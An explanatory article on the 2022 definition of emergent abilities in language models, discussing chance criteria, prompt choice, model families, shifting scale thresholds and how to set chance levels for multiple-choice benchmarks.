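# The "absent in smaller models, present in larger ones" definition of emergent abilities in language models

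## The 2022 definition and the test it sets

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. Wei, Tay and colleagues introduced this definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a survey by sixteen researchers at Google Research, Stanford, the University of North Carolina and DeepMind. They reviewed published results and identified tasks on which models failed up to a certain size and succeeded beyond it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci call this the first definition specific to language models and the one that academic papers use most. *Emergence* (2025), which follows the concept from physics to computer science, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper.

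### Models, scale and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text goes on, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a large body of text sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. People can then give the model any task they can phrase as text to continue. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022), an article by Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the Swahili for "artificial intelligence". A model that completes the sentence correctly has translated the phrase.

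The text a model receives is its prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples of the task, followed by a new case for the model to answer, and the model's parameters do not change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with the model GPT-3, typically using between 10 and 100 examples. The method is called one-shot prompting when the prompt contains one example, and zero-shot prompting when it contains only an instruction.

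Scale is the size of a model. Wei and colleagues measure it by training compute, which they count in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations in training), or by the number of parameters. A scaling curve plots performance on one task against scale, with one point per model. Developers often train a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes built by nearly the same recipe. GPT-3 is a family of eight, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each member was trained on 300 billion tokens, and training compute runs from 2.25 × 10²⁰ to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. Both measures grow by a factor of about 1,400 from the smallest member to the largest, so within the family it hardly matters which one goes on the axis. The choice can matter a good deal between families. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's Gopher but took about the same compute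 to train.

How each plotted score is calculated depends on the kind of answer. With multiple-choice questions, the model selects from a fixed list. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) end every prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its choice. With generated answers, the model writes freely and a program compares the result with a target. Exact match, the strictest such rule, scores an answer 1 if it equals the target string and 0 otherwise.

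The chance level is the expected score from a specified way of answering that does not use the ability being tested. Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A guess at the sum of two three-digit numbers will almost never be correct, so the chance level there is close to zero. Wei and colleagues use "random" for both cases.

### The sentence and the curve

Wei and colleagues start from the general idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind, which they adapt from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and trace to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Their own definition is narrower, and counts an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Later authors quote this sentence, referred to below as "the 2022 definition".

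The definition cannot be applied as it stands, because an evaluation yields a score and the definition gives no rule for deciding from that score whether an ability is present. Wei and colleagues supply the missing step by describing an emergent ability's scaling curve: performance stays near random up to a critical threshold of scale and then rises to "substantially above random". They describe few-shot prompting in almost the same way, with random performance up to a certain scale and "well-above random" performance after it. The chance criterion is this working form of the definition, in which scores are near chance up to some scale and substantially above chance beyond it. The abstract of the same paper on Google's research site, which lists the authors in order of first name (Zoph, Raffel and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent abilities of large language models*), uses this criterion in place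 of the original definition, describing emergent abilities as those with close to random performance until the model is large enough.

The one-sentence definition and the curve do not identify quite the same cases. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words, Brown and colleagues report that few-shot accuracy rises from about 7% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 32% at 1.3 billion parameters, 58% at 13 billion and 71% at 175 billion. Going by the definition alone, one could argue that the ability to answer trivia questions is absent in the smallest model and present in the largest. Wei and colleagues mention that GPT-3 set a new record on this benchmark, but they do not count the ability as necessarily emergent, because its curve is smooth and predictable. In practice, they therefore also rely on a flat stretch at chance, which the definition does not mention.

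*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also infers something beyond its definition, that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether the jumps in performance come from the models or from how they are scored. Later accounts tend to merge these claims. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the definition but adds the word "suddenly".

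### One curve, point by point

One of the eight panels in which Wei and colleagues show emergence under few-shot prompting covers MMLU, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its test set has 14,079 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The data for the panel's GPT-3 line come from the paper that introduced MMLU, so the numbers are available.

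Random guessing on the test's four-option questions would score 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface, which offered four variants that they took to have 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Those sizes correspond to roughly 5 × 10²¹, 1.2 × 10²², 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. Each model received prompts with up to five worked examples from the same subject. The three smaller models scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, so a roughly fivefold increase in size made almost no difference. The largest scored 43.9%, almost 19 points above chance.

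This is a positive result by the chance criterion, and Wei and colleagues list it with an "emergent scale" of 175 billion parameters. In practice, the emergent scale is the size of the smallest tested model that scored clearly above chance. No GPT-3 model exists between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise may have come early in that gap, late in it, or gradually across it.

The same panel shows Gopher and Chinchilla. Both score around 25% at 7 billion parameters and well above that at their next sizes, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. The ability therefore emerges at three parameter counts on this benchmark (70, 175 and 280 billion), though the training compute is similar, between 3 and 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it. The paper that introduced the benchmark had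 already reported evidence for this. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, higher than the largest GPT-3.

### When the candidate is a technique

The survey covers techniques for using or further training a model as well as tasks. For techniques, Wei and colleagues change the baseline to the same model without the technique. A technique is emergent if it gives no improvement over that baseline, or does harm, until the model is large enough. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) restates this for prompting strategies, which "fail for small models" and work only for sufficiently large ones.

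The change is easiest to see in symbols. Let s(x) be the score of a model of scale x on some task, c the chance level, and t(x) the score of the same model with the technique. The chance criterion asks for a scale x* such that

- s(x) ≈ c for x below x*, and s(x) well above c for x beyond it.

The technique form asks for a scale x* such that

- t(x) − s(x) ≤ 0 for x below x*, and t(x) − s(x) > 0 for x beyond it.

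This test for techniques does not compare performance with chance. A technique can be emergent even if a small model does the task tolerably well, as long as the technique does not help that model. The performance curves with and without the technique do not need a flat stretch or a jump. Two lines that rise steadily at different rates and cross once satisfy the condition. A positive result supports a claim about when a technique starts to help, which is weaker than the claim that small models cannot do the task at all.

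Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known case. The worked examples in the prompt spell out intermediate steps, and the model then writes its own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, Wei and colleagues find that this method outperforms standard prompting only at about 10²³ training FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters. (The Stanford HAI article puts this threshold at 10²²; the survey's text and its list of results both give 10²³.) *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the study behind the result, reports that models below that size wrote fluent but illogical chains of steps and scored lower than they did when answering directly. At around 10²⁴ FLOPs, the method raised the share of solved problems to 57%, according to Wei and Tay.

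Instruction finetuning, by contrast, alters the parameters. The developers train an existing model further on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, then test it on tasks outside the mixture. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the mixture held about 40 tasks, and the experiment covered models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The extra training substantially improved the two largest models on the unseen tasks and made the models of 8 billion parameters and below worse. One explanation in the paper is that learning the 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity. Because the smaller models' scores fell, they must have had some ability on the unseen tasks before the training, so "not present in smaller models" here means that the training did not help them. Wei and colleagues add that Victor Sanh and colleagues soon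 induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

### The emergent scales on record

For each ability, Wei and colleagues list the training compute and parameter count of the model at which it emerged. A selection follows, with the reference line for each. LaMDA and PaLM are Google model families.

| Ability or technique | Reference line | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
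|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | Chance | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | Chance | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | Chance | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers to misleading questions) | Chance | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | Chance | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
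| Writing out intermediate results, 8-digit addition | Same model without it | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Instruction finetuning | Same model without it | LaMDA, finetuned as FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, mathematics word problems | Same model without it | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

These figures reflect which model sizes laboratories had trained by 2022 and what those models could do. Wei and colleagues say they do not aim to show that a task requires a specific scale. "Larger" is also relative. The LaMDA model that first benefited from writing out its intermediate results has 40 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-3 model.

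An ability absent from every model tested so far may still appear in a larger one, as happened with the Word in Context task. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance on it even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's architecture or its training objective, which has the model predict text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of comparable size that reads in both directions. PaLM also predicts text only from left to right, but it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. If the survey had appeared before PaLM, it would have had to list the task among those that no model could do.

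### What the user has to settle

Between the sentence and a verdict on a given task stand several choices, and Wei and colleagues fix few of them.

Applying the definition requires choosing a task and a prompt. Performance on MMLU, averaged across subjects, emerges in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. But that model scores 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is about chance, so whether it has "the ability to answer exam questions" depends on the exam. Its score also depends on the prompt, falling from 43.9% on the full benchmark with worked examples to about 37.7% without them.

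The definition compares smaller models with larger ones but does not require them to be built and trained the same way. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scores above chance on 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 language-model tasks, where the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) score near chance. On these tasks, a curve combining the three model families would show an ability present in the smaller model and absent in the larger ones.

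With four answer options, uniform random guessing gives a chance level of 25%. But a model may score higher from the wording of the options alone, without understanding the question. Generated answers have no list of options from which to calculate a chance level.

Wei and colleagues concede that their definition is "potentially subjective" about what counts as near-random performance, and that any rule of thumb would be too. The three smaller GPT-3 models average within about a point of chance (25%) on MMLU, but in the social sciences the smallest scores 30.9% and the next one up 21.6%. On Word in Context, where chance is 50%, GPT-3 got about 55% on the development set with few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues did not count this result because the gain seemed unrelated to model size and disappeared on the test set.

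"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not specify how far above chance a score must rise. The gain of 19 points on MMLU qualifies, and so does Gopher's jump to more than 20% above random on TruthfulQA. Whoever plots the scores must decide whether 5 or 10 points would be enough, and on a test of how many questions.

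## Choosing the task, the prompt and the range of models

The 2022 definition is about abilities, but an evaluator can observe only a model's score on a particular dataset with a particular prompt. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, argue that the 2022 survey seems to use "ability" to mean a task. They point out that this usage assumes that the task corresponds to a real skill and that the dataset measures it properly.

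The prompt alone can change a score a great deal. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 had to remove a stray punctuation mark or space from between the letters of a word. The 175-billion-parameter model recovered 8% of the words when the prompt held only an instruction, 45% with one worked example and 67% with a hundred. On four-digit addition, the same model scored 4% with only an instruction, 14% with one example and 25.5% with many. Wei and colleagues count four-digit arithmetic as an ability that emerges in GPT-3 at this size, based on few-shot scores. An evaluator who had tried only the instruction could reasonably have concluded that even the largest model lacked the ability.

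The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Let s(x, p) be the score of a model of scale x with prompt p, and let c be the chance level. A single test can establish that

- s(x, p) ≈ c for the one prompt p that the evaluator used.

For the ability to be absent in the ordinary sense of the word, it would have to be true that

- s(x, p) ≈ c for every prompt p.

Nobody can test every possible prompt, so "absent" in the chance criterion can only mean "not shown with the prompts tried". Presence is easier to establish, because one prompt that works is enough. A poor choice of prompt tends to raise the apparent threshold, because the evaluator misses an ability that a smaller model already has and records it as emerging in a larger one.

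Wei and colleagues partly allow for this. In their section on few-shot prompting, they describe the ability to perform a task "via few-shot prompting", which ties the claim to a method. Their one-sentence definition doesn't specify a method.

### Word in Context

In the Word in Context task, a system has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built the dataset in *WiC*. The "bed" of a river and the "bed" someone sleeps in count as different meanings, while a "window" of clear weather and a "window" of time for catching thieves count as the same. Half the pairs match, so guessing scores 50%. Four people who each labelled 100 pairs without a dictionary averaged 80%.

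GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters scored 49.4% on this task with few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question and none worked well, so the negative result was not due to a single poor prompt. The survey reports that PaLM scored near chance at 62 billion parameters and above chance at 540 billion with one-shot prompts.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters, almost as many as PaLM. The model's accuracy on Word in Context was 48.6% with no examples in the prompt, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. It would count as lacking the ability with the one-shot prompts that Wei and colleagues used for their Word in Context curve, but as having it with a few more examples.

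Much smaller models had done better on Word in Context years earlier. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. The base version has 110 million parameters and the large version 340 million. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) finetuned the large version on labelled pairs from Word in Context, one of the eight tasks in their *SuperGLUE* benchmark, and it scored 69.5%. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) gives 69.6% for both versions. The largest PaLM has almost 5,000 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

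Some of the original results from Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados count against the objection that finetuning taught BERT the ability and that its score therefore doesn't show what the model could do before. They left BERT's parameters unchanged, compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that BERT computes for the shared word in each of the two sentences, and counted the pair as a match if the vectors were similar enough. They tuned only the similarity cutoff, and BERT-base still scored 65.4%. However, part of that score has little to do with word meaning. The same method scored 58.7% when they replaced BERT's vectors with a plain average of the vectors for all the words in each sentence, which ignores word order. BERT's advantage over this crude method is therefore about 7 points.

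BERT also has a different architecture and training objective from GPT-3 and PaLM. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* by prompting and finetuning models of the same design. The 1-billion-parameter model they trained, which follows PaLM's design, scored 51.4%, 47.8% and 48.9% on Word in Context with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts, which is about chance. After finetuning on the benchmark's tasks, it scored 66.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 75.2%. The labelled pairs probably do not explain most of this gain, because a small network that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados trained from scratch on the pairs reached only 53.1%.

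| Model | Parameters | Method | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | – | Similarity cutoff | 58.7% | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados |
| BERT-base | 110 million | Similarity cutoff | 65.4% | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados |
| BERT-large | 340 million | Finetuning | 69.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| PaLM design | 1 billion | One-shot prompt | 47.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| PaLM design | 1 billion | Finetuning | 66.4% | Liu and colleagues |
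| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Few-shot prompt | 49.4% | Brown and colleagues |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | Few-shot prompt | 58.5% | *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* |
| PaLM | 540 billion | Zero-shot prompt | 59.1% | Liu and colleagues |

Some of these scores come from the development set and others from the test set, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Even so, the two largest prompted models do about as well as the averaged word vectors and worse than BERT.

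The narrow claim is consistent with this evidence, since GPT-3 did not do the task from a prompt at any size, and PaLM needed more than 62 billion parameters to do it with one example. The broad claim, that models below 540 billion parameters cannot tell whether a word has changed its meaning, is false. Rogers and Luccioni argue more generally that the 2022 definition is questionable if smaller models can produce the supposedly emergent behaviour. They anticipate the objection that the small models in such studies get a lot of extra help, and reply that few-shot scores often benefit from help too, because researchers use further data to pick good prompts.

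Someone who wants to know what users can get a model to do by typing a request should test it with prompts. If the question is whether the model has learned an ability at all, for example because the ability would be dangerous, there is reason to try finetuning before calling the ability absent.

### How hard to look for a prompt

If one prompt is too few, an evaluator has to decide how many to try and how much they may differ. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both makers of the original dataset, shows how much this matters. It tested six open models on new sentence pairs, because models may have seen the original ones in training. The four prompts were the plain question, one that asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering, one that listed the word's possible senses, and one that did both. The table gives accuracy on the easier set,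 which has 2,798 pairs and broad distinctions between senses. Guessing again scores 50%.

| Model | Plain question | With reasoning | With senses | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 58.0% | 73.0% | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 65.9% | 67.0% | 75.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 85.5% | 85.9% | 93.9% | 95.3% |

The best prompt for Llama 3 is one of the weaker ones for Mistral. If an evaluator chose the prompt using the largest model and then used it for every model, the smaller models could look worse than they are. The choice of prompt also matters more for the small Llama model, whose score rises almost 18 points from its worst prompt to its best, than for the large one, whose score rises about 10.

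Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the task itself, which does not specify how finely to divide a word's senses. One pair uses "club" for a social or sporting club and for a body that makes decisions. The annotators counted both as the same sense, an organised group, so a model that separates them is marked wrong. Human reviewers traced many of the errors to ambiguous labels or to a different view of where one sense ends and the next begins. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had met the same problem when they built the original dataset. They removed pairs with subtle distinctions, and human accuracy on a sample of the removed pairs was only 57%. A low score on this task can therefore reflect disagreement with the annotators as well as a failure to understand the words.

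Listing the senses also changes what the test measures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the list gives the model extra information about the word, so some of the improvement may come from an easier task. The main difficulty with searching for better prompts is that a new prompt can change the task. Adding a dictionary entry arguably does this, unlike rewording the question. Evaluators can deal with this problem by first deciding what information a prompt may contain, then varying only the wording and the worked examples.

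The search for a prompt also needs a limit, which should be the same for every model. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 language models in which all of them were sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the number and choice of worked examples. Trying many prompts will therefore usually find a better one, but some of the apparent gains will be luck. On the 638 pairs in the development set for Word in Context, the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If an evaluator tried 20 prompts on such a model and the results were independent, the best score would average nearly 54%. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. GPT-3 scored 55% on the development set but failed this check.

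### How small "smaller" may be

The definition also sets no lower limit on model size. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post that answers critics of the 2022 survey, Jason Wei relays a point from the computational linguist Tal Linzen that a model with one or two parameters will perform at random on almost any task. Nearly every ability that some model has is therefore absent in small enough models and present in larger ones, so it counts as emergent. Linzen suggested naming a specific size threshold. Wei agrees that this could be good, though he doubts that many people are making the objection.

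The objection deserves more weight than that, because the model families in the survey start at very different sizes. The smallest LaMDA model has 2.1 million parameters, the smallest GPT-3 model has 125 million, and the smallest PaLM model has 8 billion, nearly 4,000 times as many as LaMDA's. A LaMDA curve is almost certain to begin with a flat stretch at chance, because a model with 2 million parameters can do very little. If both LaMDA and PaLM had the same ability from 1 billion parameters upwards, LaMDA's curve would meet the chance criterion and PaLM's would show no flat stretch.

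A lower bound on model size is informative only if the models just above it could have succeeded at the task. One way to check this is to give them an easier version in the same format. For example, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time but scored below 10% on every harder operation. It could evidently read the prompt and return a number, so its failure on four-digit sums can be attributed to the arithmetic. A model that also fails at two digits may not have understood the prompt, and including many such models lengthens the flat part of the curve without strengthening the case for emergence.

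### Which models to put on one curve

Models from a single family differ in fewer ways, but size may not be the only thing that varies. The PaLM models were all trained on 780 billion tokens, and the GPT-3 models were also all trained on the same amount of text. The amount varied within LaMDA and Chinchilla. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens, the next size up on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. Chinchilla's largest model has ten times the parameters of the next one down, but it was also trained on nearly seven times as much text, and its training took about 66 times the compute.

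In the survey's LaMDA example, the arithmetic score starts to rise at about 68 billion parameters, where the amount of training text also more than doubles. The rise may come from the larger network, the additional text or both. Training compute reflects both, so it is the safer measure of scale for families in which the amount of text varies. Testing the effect of parameter count alone requires a family like GPT-3 or PaLM, in which the amount of text stays fixed.

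An ability can emerge in one model family and be absent from larger models in another. PaLM scores above chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not, including spotting anachronisms, understanding metaphors, solving logic grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. This PaLM model has about a third as many parameters as GPT-3 but took almost as much compute to train, at 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs against 3.1 × 10²³. It took about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from changes such as splitting numbers into separate digits. They did not test these explanations, because training a model for each difference would cost too much. A claim that these abilities emerge has to name the model family, because they emerge in PaLM but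 GPT-3 and LaMDA lack them at every size tested. An evaluator would need to find a similar threshold in several families to say that an ability emerges at some scale in language models in general.

### Thresholds that moved

Even within one kind of model, the size at which an ability appears depends on what developers know how to do at the time. In 2021, instruction finetuning helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but it soon worked at 11 billion with an architecture that usually does better after finetuning. Wei and colleagues also cite InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models trained partly on human feedback about their answers. Human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models across a broad set of uses.

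The apparent threshold fell by a factor of about 50, but the studies did not all use the same measurement. The 2021 study compared scores on unseen tasks with and without the extra training, whereas the InstructGPT result rests on human judgements of the answers. Together, the results show that small models can follow instructions usefully, but they do not track one threshold on the same test.

MMLU allows a cleaner comparison because the test stayed the same. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) lists scores with five worked examples. Gopher reached 60.0%, Chinchilla reached 67.6% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and PaLM reached 69.3% with 540 billion parameters. The paper's main experiment concerns another way to move a threshold: continuing PaLM's training briefly with a different objective. This raised PaLM's MMLU score only to 70.7%, but Wei and colleagues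 report that the same procedure produced emergent performance on several BIG-Bench tasks without enlarging the model.

GPT-3's training objective may also have contributed to its failures, as Brown and colleagues suspected. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tests DeBERTa, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters that reads text in both directions, with the same prompts used for GPT-3. With one worked example, DeBERTa averaged 68.4% across the eight SuperGLUE language tasks, against 68.9% for GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. A model more than 100 times smaller can therefore nearly match GPT-3's average from prompts alone, though this does not settle how the two compare on Word in Context.

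Zhou and colleagues provide more recent scores for the Word in Context task. On their harder set, which draws fine distinctions between senses, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 59.1% with the plain question, and Mistral with 7 billion scored 59.7%. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 59.1% zero-shot on the original dataset. The datasets differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but chance is almost exactly 50% on both, and the small models are clearly above it. A second 8-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on the output of a larger reasoning model, scored 69.9% on the harder set. The parameter threshold for this kind of task has fallen from 540 billion to 7 billion or less in four years, though the training compute required has probably fallen by less, because developers now train small models on much more text than they did in 2020.

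A threshold therefore needs a date. "Absent in smaller models" can only refer to the smaller models that existed when someone ran the test.

### What to fix before scoring

The task, the prompt and the range of model sizes all affect whether an ability counts as emergent, so evaluators should choose them before they see any scores. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the prompt or the range of sizes until a flat stretch in the scores appears or disappears.

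- **The task:** the dataset, the split, and whether the verdict concerns an average or each part separately. For Word in Context, this includes how finely the labels divide a word's senses.
- **The prompt:** the information it may contain, the number of worked examples, and how many wordings each model gets. If the evaluators plan to draw conclusions about what a model has learned, they should also say whether they will try finetuning.
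- **The scoring rule:** how the model's output becomes a right or wrong answer. Megatron-Turing NLG answered Word in Context by whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability. The published zero-shot score for GPT-3 on the same task is 0.00%. A model that gave the same answer to every pair would get half of them right, so a score of zero more likely reflects the scoring than the model's grasp of word meanings.
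- **The family:** the models on the curve, how much text each one saw, and whether the horizontal axis shows parameters or training compute.
- **The range:** the smallest and largest models, the sizes between them, and a reason for the lower bound, such as success on an easier version of the task.

For Word in Context, a claim that meets these conditions would be that PaLM models, each trained on 780 billion tokens and given one worked example in the prompt, score near 50% at 62 billion parameters and clearly above 50% at 540 billion. This claim is much narrower than the 2022 definition, but another laboratory could check it.

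## Setting the chance level for multiple-choice tasks

The chance criterion compares each model's score with a chance level, so the choice of level can change the verdict. If the level is too low, evaluators will credit the ability to models that only pick up hints from the answer options, and if it is too high, they will overlook models that have the ability. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually set the level at one divided by the number of options. Other baselines exist, and each corresponds to a different way of answering without the ability.

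### One over the number of options

With k options per question, the simplest chance level is 1/k. Mosolova and Seddah (2026) use it in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* for TriviaRoomQA, a benchmark of four-option quiz questions in six languages, so their baseline is 25%. The weakest of the 30 open models they tested, OLMo-3-7B, answered 38% correctly in English, 34% in French and 32% in each of the other four languages. Whether 32% shows any knowledge of the answers depends on whether 25% is the right baseline.

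The figure 1/k is exact for someone who picks every option with equal probability. It can also hold for a less even-handed guesser. Suppose that a model ignores the content of the question and the options, and chooses position i with probability qᵢ. Suppose also that the correct answer is in position i with probability rᵢ. The model's expected score is then

- q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₖrₖ.

This sum equals 1/k if either the model's guesses or the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions. It can differ from 1/k if both are uneven, for example when a model prefers the first option and the correct answer is often first. The calculation does not apply if the model's choice depends on what the options say, because the wording may distinguish the right option from the wrong ones.

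A chance level of 1/k is suitable when every question has k options, the evaluator has shuffled them, and their wording doesn't hint at the answer. The first two conditions are easy to check, but the wording often does hint at the answer.

### Questions with different numbers of options

When the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all the questions, where k is the number of options for each question. If a test has 60 questions with four options and 40 with two, a uniform guesser can expect 60 × 0.25 = 15 correct answers on the first group and 40 × 0.5 = 20 on the second, so the chance level is 35%. Using the most common number of options would give 25%, and dividing one by the average number of options, 3.2, would give about 31%. Both are too low. With the 25% baseline, a model that scored 35% by guessing would appear to be ten points above chance.

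Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, calculated this average for exam questions from Tel Aviv University and got 28%. Of the two small models they tested, Mathstral scored 21.94% and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 31.01%. They concluded that neither was significantly above guessing. Llama scored three points above the 28% baseline, but would have been six points above a baseline of 25%. The choice of baseline hardly mattered for the two large models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which scored 57% and 62%.

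Averaging the chance level over questions sometimes makes almost no difference. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) used 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. All but 20 had four options, and those 20 had three, which raised the chance level from 25% to 25.04%. The number of options varies much more in TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misleading questions on which Gopher jumped above chance. The version used in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) has between 2 and 12 options per question, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from 50% to about 8%.

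*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes two other versions of TruthfulQA. One has four options and a chance level of 25%, and the other, a 2025 revision, has two options and a chance level of 50%. A reader who knows only that a model scored 45% "on TruthfulQA" cannot tell whether it did better than random guessing.

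### The commonest answer and the favourite letter

A guesser who knows which answer is most often correct can score above 1/k by always choosing it. This strategy's score, called the majority baseline, equals the share of questions with that answer. It matters most for classification tasks, where the same few labels apply to every question and one may be correct much more often than the others.

In *BenchMarker*, for example, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to judge whether exam questions broke particular rules of good question-writing, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On questions from student exams, Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, was right 93% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but a judge could have scored the same without reading the questions, by always answering "not flawed".

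The majority baseline can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-5 was right 87% of the time on the same labels, six points below the majority baseline, yet it agreed with the human labels much more than Gemma did once Balepur and colleagues corrected for chance. It flagged some questions as flawed and was often right, but each wrong flag lowered its accuracy. When one label dominates, evaluators need a measure that gives credit for finding the rare label.

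In ordinary multiple-choice tests the options differ from question to question, so a guesser can only favour a position or a letter. Weak models often do. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that GPT-2 models tend to answer "A" when the prompt contains no worked examples. A model that always answers "A" scores whatever share of the questions has "A" as the correct answer. A preference for particular letters, combined with an uneven answer key, may help to explain why the two smallest GPT-3 models scored on opposite sides of 25% in MMLU's social-science subjects, although the averages alone cannot confirm this.

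Evaluators can remove the effect of a model's preference for certain letters by varying the position of the correct answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues made four copies of each question, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and averaged the model's accuracy over the copies. A model that always gives the same letter then scores exactly 25%. This takes four times as many model runs, but it makes 1/k a valid chance level again for any model that guesses without using the content. Evaluators can also do a quicker check by counting how often the model gives each letter. If nearly all its answers are "A", its score reflects how often "A" is the correct answer.

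*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) presents each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and measures how consistently a model picks the same option. A model that always answers "A" would score 25% on a four-option question, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model that consistently picks the same wrong option can still score highly, so the measure reflects a model's ability to handle the format, not its knowledge of the answers.

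Cavalin and colleagues count a question as correct only if the model answers enough altered versions of it correctly. They shuffle the options, replace wrong options with "none of the above", and pair the correct option with each wrong one in turn. A four-option question yields 20 versions. If the evaluator requires all 20 to be right, the chance level is close to zero. But this also penalises knowledge that a model shows on only some versions. Even GPT-4o lost at least ten points under the full requirement. Such a strict rule would keep models near the bottom of a scaling curve up to larger sizes and could make the later rise look steeper.

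### Correcting a score for chance

Scores with different chance levels are hard to compare directly. The chance-corrected score puts them on one scale. If a is the accuracy and c the chance level, it is

- (a − c) / (1 − c).

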